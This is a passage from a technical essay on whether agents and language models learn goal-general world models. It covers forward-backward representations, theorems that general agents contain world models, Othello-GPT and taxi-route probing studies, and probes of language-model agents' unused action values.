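M_z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

where M_z counts discounted visits under the policy π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which s′ appears. F represents where the agent will go, and B represents how a state can be reached. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

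The proof that this yields optimal policies is short:

1. For a reward r, average r(s′) B(s′) over the training data and call the result z_r.

2. Multiplying the visits in M_z by their rewards gives the value of each action. With z set to z_r, this sum equals F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

3. The policy for z_r already takes the action that maximizes this number. It is therefore choosing the best action according to its own correct values, and such a policy is optimal.

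Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, a robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man. With enough dimensions, it matched agents trained specifically to reach goal positions. Its agents could also head for the nearer of two targets, or avoid forbidden positions that were not specified during training. Subtracting a multiple of a position's B vector from the target's B vector makes the agent avoid that position.

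Training uses goals but never the environment's rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as "pseudo reward-free", because each z drawn in training stands for a task and determines a policy. The agent has practised on so many artificial goals that no particular one shapes its knowledge. The agent has internal separability in that z contains the goal while F and B contain the knowledge. However, F stores that knowledge as the consequences of pursuing each goal rather than as a single description of the environment.

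### The cost in rank and data

The equation for F and B can hold exactly in a finite environment if the two vectors are long enough. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that the vectors need at least as many dimensions, d, as there are state-action pairs. A four-room grid with 104 squares and four actions would need 416, and continuous states would need infinitely many. Engineers use far fewer, often around 100 or less, which limits the agent to a rank-d approximation of M.

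With a finite d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B, which is another form of the limit on successor features. The method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Zheng and colleagues show that for some rewards the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large. Touati and Ollivier expect the method to lose mainly local detail, because a low-rank approximation tends to preserve long-range structure. In a maze with d = 25, their agent often stopped right next to its goal.

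Designers can use fewer dimensions if they know which facts future rewards will depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the character's position. The agent could then pursue any reward based on that position, but none based on where the monsters are. This choice is reasonable for navigation, and it makes the representation task-shaped for a family of tasks rather than a single one.

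Some goals, such as spending equal time in every state, are not sums of rewards because they depend on the agent's whole pattern of visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example where an exact forward-backward representation may fail to produce the uniformly random policy that is optimal for such a goal.

The method also needs data from every place a future goal might involve, and Touati and Ollivier say that it does not solve exploration. When it learns from a fixed dataset, it has to estimate the results of policies that were never run, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of errors for actions outside the dataset. Researchers have usually collected the data with a separate exploration method. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) instead trains several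 versions of F and uses their uncertainty to guide exploration, which reduced the experience needed.

Most zero-shot tests also have the agent explore in one phase and use what it learned in another. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* sets a harder standard, requiring the agent to acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful and then transfer it within the same uninterrupted lifetime.

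### Zero-shot results

In 2022, Touati and colleagues compared zero-shot agents, which used forward-backward representations and trained without the reward, with ordinary agents that trained on the same recordings with the reward included. Across 13 simulated control tasks, the zero-shot agents reached 85 per cent of the ordinary agents' performance with a good set of recordings. This is strong evidence that dynamics and rewards can be separated in practice, at least for these robots and rewards.

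Zheng and colleagues found that the method's learning target moves as training proceeds, because F determines the policy and the policy determines what F should predict. The usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge therefore does not apply. In an environment with only three states and three actions, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns the future state visits of only one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, so F no longer takes z as an input. The agent still chooses the action with the highest F · z, which amounts to one step of policy improvement over the data-collecting policy. In the three-state environment, all the errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less, but they were measured against one-step FB's own, easier target.

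Zheng and colleagues then compared the two methods with five others on ten sets of simulated robot tasks. They reimplemented all the methods, because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. These are some of the scores, which are comparable only within a row:

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
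| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

One-step FB was the best method, or close to it, in five of the ten sets. This is surprising because its F depends on one policy, just as ψ did for the robot at the junction. The junction example suggests why it can still work. If the data-collecting policy chooses the doors in the hall at random, entering the hall is worth 4.05 for the storeroom job, which is half the correct 8.1 but still more than the dock's 0.9. Exploratory data include some information about many possible futures, instead of detailed information about the one future that a single-goal policy would produce. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that one-step FB may fail when a task needs several steps of policy improvement.

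The scores also show that these agents are far from handling every reward. No method is best on every task, and on the cube tasks both versions of FB do very badly when they learn from the simulator's state. Zheng and colleagues suspect that goals rewarding a single outcome suit methods that explicitly learn distances to goals. One-step FB separates knowledge from the goal more cleanly than FB does, because its F does not depend on z, but this does not ensure that the agent behaves well under a new goal.

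### An explicit interface for the reward

Successor features make it easy to change goals because the agent only has to find new weights. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) contrasts this with general world models, which need a planning algorithm for each new task. As with MuZero, engineers cannot apply a reward defined by positions directly to a latent state.

In August 2026, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, addressed this by adding symbols to DreamerV3. From its latent state, the model predicts a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. It then calculates the reward from those properties alone:

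P(r | latent state) = Σₛ P(r | s) P(s | latent state)

where s is a possible setting of the properties. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in the goal's column and, independently, 0.8 that it is in the goal's row, the probability of a reward is 0.72. To change the goal, an engineer writes new coordinates into P(r | s) and leaves the rest alone. The latent state can keep other facts that matter for control, such as the direction the agent is facing.

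Tamassia and colleagues trained each model on a single task in one of five environments. Four were sets of rooms with the goal in the top-right room, and the fifth was Sokoban. They then moved the goal to the opposite room, or in Sokoban the boxes' targets to the opposite side, and planned with the model using Monte Carlo tree search. Models that had received the true properties throughout training succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts, and those that had received them only in a few important places succeeded in 69.6 per cent. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3 per cent, so most failures came from the limited search. However, the learned models failed at long distances, and none reached the most distant goal in the larger 3D environment.

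In another test, Tamassia and colleagues froze the world model and trained a new policy inside it. Models with full labels adapted to all five new tasks almost immediately. DreamerV3, with a new reward predictor trained on relabelled recordings, failed on nearly all of them, but it had never received the labels and had not reliably learned the original task in two of the environments. A fairer comparison for DreamerV3 is a neurosymbolic model that also received no labels and relied on relabelled recordings. That model adapted to four of the five tasks.

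Without labels, the symbols may not mean what their names suggest. A model trained only to predict one goal's reward only has to distinguish the goal from everywhere else, so it could give many different places the same coordinates. It would then assign the new reward to the wrong places. The choice of symbols also limits which rewards can be specified. In Sokoban the symbols are the positions of the boxes, so they couldn't be used to reward the agent for standing in a particular corner, even if the latent state contained the agent's position.

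These models come closest to internal separability because the reward is a separate function that a person can read and replace. The old policy and value function still reflect the old goal, but both tests discard them. Practical separability is limited to goals that the symbols can describe, in places the training data cover. Whoever chooses the symbols must therefore know in advance what future goals will be about, as the designers of the robot arm did when they chose its 12 distances.

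## How broad an agent's goals must be before it needs a full model

Zero-shot agents learn a lot about their environments by training on many artificial goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent cannot become good at many goals without learning how its environment works, if the goals are varied enough and take several steps. This holds whatever the agent's design or training.

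### Goals without rewards

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward function, and the agent is given goals instead. The simplest goals require the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or at any time in the future. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these simple goals, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

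The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action from the goal and the history so far. For every composite goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.5 must achieve it at least 30 per cent of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate, P̂, with

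|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.5 and goals have a depth of 51, the error is at most 0.10 if δ is 0 and about 0.14 if δ is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the limit rises to 0.32, but increasing the depth to 501 lowers it to 0.10. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, if it keeps up that rate over very long goals.

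Rare events are an exception. If an outcome's probability P is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, so an agent can treat the outcome as impossible and still meet the requirement.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot can always return to the corridor, and somebody wants to know how likely it is to reach the office when it drives forward. The robot can also sound a horn or flash a lamp. It receives this composite goal:

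- sound the horn, then reach the office at most k times in 25 attempts, or
- flash the lamp, then reach the office more than k times in 25 attempts.

Its first action commits it to one of the alternatives. Since each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.8, the best chances of completing them are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
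| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

An optimal robot flashes the lamp for every k from 0 to 19 and first sounds the horn at k = 20. Dividing 20 by 25 gives the correct probability, 0.8. A robot with a δ of 0.5 can choose the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore first sound the horn at a k of 19, 20 or 21, which would give an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

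Each attempt adds two items to the sequence and the first action adds one, so 25 attempts require a depth of 51. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The experimenter needs to know only the robot's first action for each goal and doesn't have to watch it drive. The proof uses only one goal for each value of k, so the result would hold even if the agent failed most other composite goals.

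### Goals for the next step only

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve at the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability.

Suppose the robot drives forward whenever its goal is to be in the office at the next step. Driving forward must then be at least as likely to get it there as turning back. But driving forward would be optimal even if both probabilities were 0 or both were 1, so the robot's choices show how its actions rank but not how likely any of them is to succeed. Longer goals can reveal these probabilities because they compare different numbers of successes over repeated attempts at the same action.

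### Recovering models from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. All of them failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents. These are the average errors:

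| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 50 helped very little, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. The experiment shows that the procedure can work on agents that are good only on average. However, each agent had an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, but the experiment does not test whether an agent built without a model would learn one.

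### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent always knows the current state and never chooses at random. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed the last two assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

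An agent that chooses randomly can hide its knowledge of P or do without it. A robot that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would choose the better alternative half the time, which is enough for a δ of 0.5, yet its choices would contain no information about P. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. His bound is also looser, allowing an error of 0.18 instead of 0.10 for a P of 0.5, 25 attempts and a δ of 0. The error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

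The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 25 attempts. Its only real decision is the first one, and it must know P to make that decision well. The goals still refer to the true states, so a robot could reach the office 20 times without knowing it had been there. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry.

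Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that if the environment can be reset, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of what it will observe. Resets let the same history recur, so the experimenter can query the agent repeatedly. The agent sees only part of the environment's state, which is closer to the situation of a robot with a camera.

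Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 20 successes in 25 attempts" includes millions of possible sequences. He replaces such goals with a choice between two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the robot would rather try for seven successes in a row than for one failure, but would rather try for one failure than for eight successes in a row. If the robot is optimal, then

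P⁷ ≥ 1 − P ≥ P⁸

and P must lie between 0.796 and 0.812. Two questions are enough here to locate P within less than 0.02.

### The same goal in changed environments

An agent may also have to learn about the world because the world changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. Suppose an agent decides whether to take a coat by checking whether people in the street are carrying umbrellas. Normally it needs to know only that umbrellas and rain go together. If somebody hands out free umbrellas, an agent that knows about this should stop relying on them. To respond correctly to changes of this kind, it has to know that rain causes people to carry umbrellas, not the reverse.

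Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which records how variables influence one another and with what probabilities. They consider interventions that change one or more variables, and random mixtures of those interventions. If an agent chooses optimally under all of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct the network, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. As in the later proof, the method finds the points at which the agent's choice switches. A single decision is enough here because the experimenter sets the proportions of the mixture, which provide a known scale to measure against. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

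The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the outcome through the environment, such as taking a coat, which does not change the weather. It does not cover Markov decision processes, where actions can change the state, as when a robot changes its position by driving forward.

The reconstructed network also includes only variables that directly or indirectly affect how well the agent does at its one goal. If the colour of the corridor lights never mattered to that goal, an agent could be perfectly robust in this sense with a model that left the colour out, so its model would be causal but still task-shaped.

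An agent that can pursue a wide range of goals may still lack causal knowledge. Transition probabilities are enough for planning towards any goal, but they do not always reveal what causes what, because two variables can change together at each step in a way that is compatible with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

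### Between one goal and all goals

These results fit the theory of value equivalence, in which a model for a single reward can be wrong about almost everything, but adding enough value functions rules out the wrong models. For a goal-conditioned agent, the either-or goals similarly rule out wrong models, one transition at a time.

Which facts the goals depend on matters more than how many goals there are. The delivery robot could master a thousand goals that involve only the office and the dock without learning anything about a storeroom. The theorem does not apply to MuZero, which optimizes one reward and cannot be given a different goal.

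Most agents that accept different goals are good at some and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable. They prove that an agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed level at every goal depth unless it is optimal. Small shortfalls can compound over a long goal. For example, an agent with 99 per cent of the best possible chance of success at each of 100 independent steps has only 37 per cent of the best possible chance of completing them all.

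Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. The agent chooses between exactly r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. If its failure rate on these goals is δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 25 attempts, a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, this is 0.055, about half of the 0.105 that the earlier bound allows. But the second term does not shrink as n grows, so the earlier bound is tighter for very long goals.

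An agent's behaviour reveals much less about transitions it handles badly. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent fails too often at a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would be competent. Someone who saw only the behaviour could not tell whether the agent had a wrong model or had planned badly with the right one.

An experiment in a maze with 625 states illustrated this. The agent reliably took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. As in the earlier experiments, these agents planned with an explicit model. Deciding which transitions pass also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so the test is a way to check an agent in an environment that the tester already understands, such as a simulator.

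### Whether the agent can use what its policy contains

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. The agent may not use that information to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows in any deeper sense.

An agent could pass the test without anything resembling a model. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Testing each combination with 25 attempts takes 25 either-or goals, so a table of 50,000 first actions would cover them all. Since the goals have no deadline, the agent could choose its first action from the table and then wander at random, taking the required action whenever it reached the right state. Anyone could recover the transition probabilities from this agent, but the agent could not use them to find a quick route to a new destination.

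Such an agent's knowledge is not separate from its goals, because every entry in the table is an answer to a particular goal. If an engineer extracted the probabilities and gave them to a planner, the resulting system would have practical separability, but the separability would come from the engineer and the planner.

The best reply is that nobody could store a table covering every composite goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. An agent that does well across much of that range, on goals it has never practised, must compute its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because a small and fairly repetitive set of goals satisfies its conditions.

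Richens and colleagues note that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so anything that can be recovered from the policy can also be recovered from the network. We need other evidence to tell whether the agent uses that information, such as the patching experiments on Leela, or tests with goals unlike any the agent has practised. Recovering knowledge from the policy can also miss some of what the agent knows. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, we may learn very little from its choices, while a probe on its activations might still find the model.

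## Whether predictive pretraining gives language models goal-general knowledge

According to the theorem on general agents, an agent has to learn how its environment works if it is good at enough varied goals. A language model starts its training with no goal of this kind. In the first stage, called pretraining, it reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training reduces

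−Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the ith token. This looks like the opposite of MuZero's training, because the loss contains no reward and covers everything in the text. If a model learns about the world in this way, its knowledge might serve any goal that somebody gives it later.

But the loss does not give every fact equal weight. Suppose knowing a rare fact raises the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 1 once in a million tokens, while a slightly better grasp of grammar raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 once in a hundred. The grammar then reduces the average loss about 2,600 times as much as the fact does, and a network with limited capacity will learn the grammar first. The distribution of text therefore shapes what a language model learns, much as the reward shapes what MuZero learns.

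A language model trained on written logs of the delivery robot's trips would have to predict the colour of the corridor lights if the logs included it, even though the colour has no effect on deliveries. If the logs recorded only the robot's moves, the model could ignore the colour.

### The board in Othello-GPT

Board games let researchers check what a network has learned from text alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and the 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to imitate.

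Othello-GPT's preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. When Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular opening move, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the network could not have relied on memorizing whole games.

A small nonlinear probe could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, misidentifying the contents of a square as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were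 up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

The network also uses this board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc on it by adding a vector to the network's activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the added vector. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board.

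A player could use this board to try to win or to lose, so the knowledge is not specific to either goal. However, predicting legal moves does not always require the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it may use simpler rules late in the game, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves.

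### Maps learned from taxi routes

High next-token accuracy can be misleading evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game like Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. Nearly perfect prediction of which tokens are legal may therefore require almost none of the model of the game that perfect prediction would require.

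Vafa and colleagues tested this on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start and destination of a trip, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One set contained the shortest routes, another contained routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and a third contained random walks. They trained a separate network on each set and measured two things besides whether the next turn was legal.

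The compression test measured whether the network accepted the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The distinction test measured whether the network could identify continuations that were legal from one place but not from another. A perfect model scores 1 on every measure.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
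|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, however, the share of valid trips fell from 99 to 66 per cent. The random-walk network was much more robust, completing 51 per cent of its trips even when they replaced three-quarters of its turns. But a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had come close to recovering the real map.

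Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the random-walk network's activations. From these, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections at least 90 per cent of the time. At intersections they had not used to train the probe, they could also predict the next intersection after a legal move 89.2 per cent of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the correct move from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 tests, compared with 8 per cent when they used the representations of random intersections.

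Beckmann and colleagues think the network's map is good and attribute the bad routes to errors in tracking the taxi's position on it. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so another intersection can interfere when the signal for the true position is weak. This happens most often when the taxi has already made many turns but is still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the activations at the end of both routes still identified the correct shared intersection. Strengthening the position signal partly solved the problem, raising the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

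They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. This is good evidence that the network stores the streets and the direction of the destination in separate parts. The separation is incomplete, because changing only the destination usually weakened the signal for the taxi's current position.

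The other networks show how much this knowledge depends on the data. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained with altered street lengths. Capacity does not explain the difference, because the altered-length network was the same size as the random-walk network, and a much smaller random-walk network reached 99.7 per cent. The random-walk training set was about three times as large as the altered-length set, which may have helped, but it also covered many more ways of moving through the city.

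All these networks learned by predicting the next token, without a reward. But the shortest routes in their training data came from a procedure with a goal, and that goal determined which parts of the map the network had to learn. Limited data coverage thus shaped the network's knowledge, as it would for a robot whose recordings contain only deliveries. In the smaller random-walk network, a loss for predicting the network's own next latent state, much like the self-prediction losses in MuZero's successors, raised the accuracy of predicted street connections from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent.

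### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model trained on varied data may still learn regularities that work for prediction but not for a new question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions with an R² above 0.9999, even in unseen systems. Newton's law of gravity can generate all these orbits, so they tested whether the network could use it for a related task.

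They trained the network further on the forces acting on planets in our solar system, supplying 1 per cent of the correct answers. It predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In the correct formula, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a model received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same search found the correct formula.

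The network may have failed partly because it lacked information about mass, which it needed to predict the force. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its path reveals very little about its mass. The lack of information about mass cannot explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could calculate from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes a geometric fit, which predicts what happens next, from physical laws, which determine why it happens.

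Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small number of examples. A network that used the board to learn this task should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than one that started from random parameters, which scored 0.708. The pretrained transformer was worse at giving different labels to different positions, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

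When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. They suggest that pretraining teaches a network to group positions by their legal moves. This grouping resembles state abstractions in reinforcement learning, but it is based on the next token instead of the reward or value.

A network that groups states this way can still represent the rest of the board or map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal moves but still distinguished nearly all of them. A probe can therefore find a complete map or board in a network even if the network does not use it well after training on a few examples of a new task.

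### What rewards add or remove

After pretraining, developers often train language models on rewards, for example for solving a mathematics problem. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores each one. The advantage of an answer is

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is its reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the advantages are 1 for the correct answers and −1 for the others. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, none has an advantage, and the group teaches the model nothing about how to solve the problem.

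This method works best when the model can already succeed some of the time. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that training on examples and rewards works well for bringing out abilities a model already has, but poorly for adding new ones. They wanted a 2-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of its plans before acting. When they introduced these predictions only after pretraining, the model learned to write plausible forecasts that were often wrong or misleading.

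They obtained better results by adding an intermediate stage, in which the model learned from a large collection of recorded tasks with summaries of what happened next. They then rewarded it for predicting events that really occurred, and for giving accurate estimates of its chance of success. If q is the estimate and I is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for the estimate is

I − (q − I)²

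An estimate of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99 if the model succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. Reward training can therefore improve a model's predictions when the reward depends on their accuracy. The experiments cover only one small model on search and mathematics, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about what reward training can add.

They also do not measure what reward training removes. A reward for solving mathematics problems does not directly favor keeping or erasing a model's knowledge of geography, but both kinds of knowledge share the same parameters, so training on one could damage the other. MuZero has no such knowledge to lose, because it has no earlier stage of broad prediction.

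A change in a model's answers does not show that it has forgotten something. Suppose a reward trains a model to answer every yes-or-no question incorrectly. To do this reliably, the model still has to work out the correct answer. A model rewarded for always answering "yes" would not need to keep any of that knowledge. Both models would answer "yes" to questions whose correct answer is "no", so a few such questions could not distinguish them. Researchers would need to probe each model's activations before and after the reward training, and test how quickly each could learn to answer correctly again.

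### Knowing the better action and choosing the worse one

A language model can also fail to act on useful knowledge it has, even if it was never trained to answer falsely. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models as agents in two environments. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map and can see only the neighbouring squares. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction. The agents often got stuck, and the smallest model repeated a pair of actions in 81.2 per cent of its Grid attempts.

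Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to compare the values of the available actions. For Grid, they calculated the values from the shortest route to the goal on the part of the map the agent had seen. For WebShop, they let the agent continue 40 times from each product it could click on and averaged the final rewards. The probes often identified the better action in states where the agent chose a worse one. The agent was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8 per cent of states in Grid and 12.7 per cent in WebShop.

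They then used the probe to choose an action and changed the activations to make the agent more likely to take it. The first two columns give the share of states where the probe was right and the agent was wrong. The other columns give the results before and after the intervention.

| Model | Grid, better action not chosen | WebShop, better action not chosen | Grid success | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
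| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The probe had an advantage over the agent, because Luo and colleagues trained it on the correct values while the agent received only a prompt. The probe's success shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the actions, but not that the model had calculated a value for each one. The model might instead have stored a map from which a linear probe could estimate the distances. The probe did rank actions correctly when an obstacle forced the agent to take a detour, so it was not relying on straight-line distance.

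The intervention is stronger evidence that this information can affect the agent's choices. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Luo and colleagues got better results, especially in later layers, from a direction based on how activations naturally differed between more and less valuable actions. In Grid, they also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe, which may account for some of the improvement.

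These three models are small and no longer recent, and other agents fail for a different reason. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had language-model agents keep a written record of the state of their environment and compared it with the true state after every step. In 71 to 78 per cent of the failed runs they analysed, the record became seriously wrong before the agent's first invalid action, typically by two steps. In one puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had to track five items but never when it had to track 20 or more. Stronger models handled larger problems before failing.

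Song and Cai examined a written record but did not probe activations, as Luo and colleagues did. A written record can be wrong even if the correct state is still readable from the activations. Luo and colleagues' Grid had only 25 squares, and a probe could recover the visible part of the map almost perfectly. On a larger map, an agent might lose track of its surroundings and so have no correct knowledge to ignore.

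Pretraining therefore gives language models much more goal-general knowledge than MuZero's training would, though not enough for arbitrary goals. A model is most likely to succeed at a new goal if the goal depends on distinctions that helped predict the training text, such as the layout of streets in the random walks. It may lack the necessary knowledge if the text came from a narrow range of behaviour, or if a shortcut predicted the text equally well. Even with the knowledge, the model must still connect it to the goal and choose an action, so a readable map is evidence of internal separability but not of practical separability.

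### Predicting the winner instead of the result

Broad prediction may be inefficient for an agent that makes only one kind of decision. Some research agents write programs that train machine-learning models, then run each program and keep the best one. A run can take hours, so developers have tried using language models to predict how each program would perform. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more task-shaped alternative, a World Reward Model. It takes the task and the candidate programs as input and predicts only which program will score highest.

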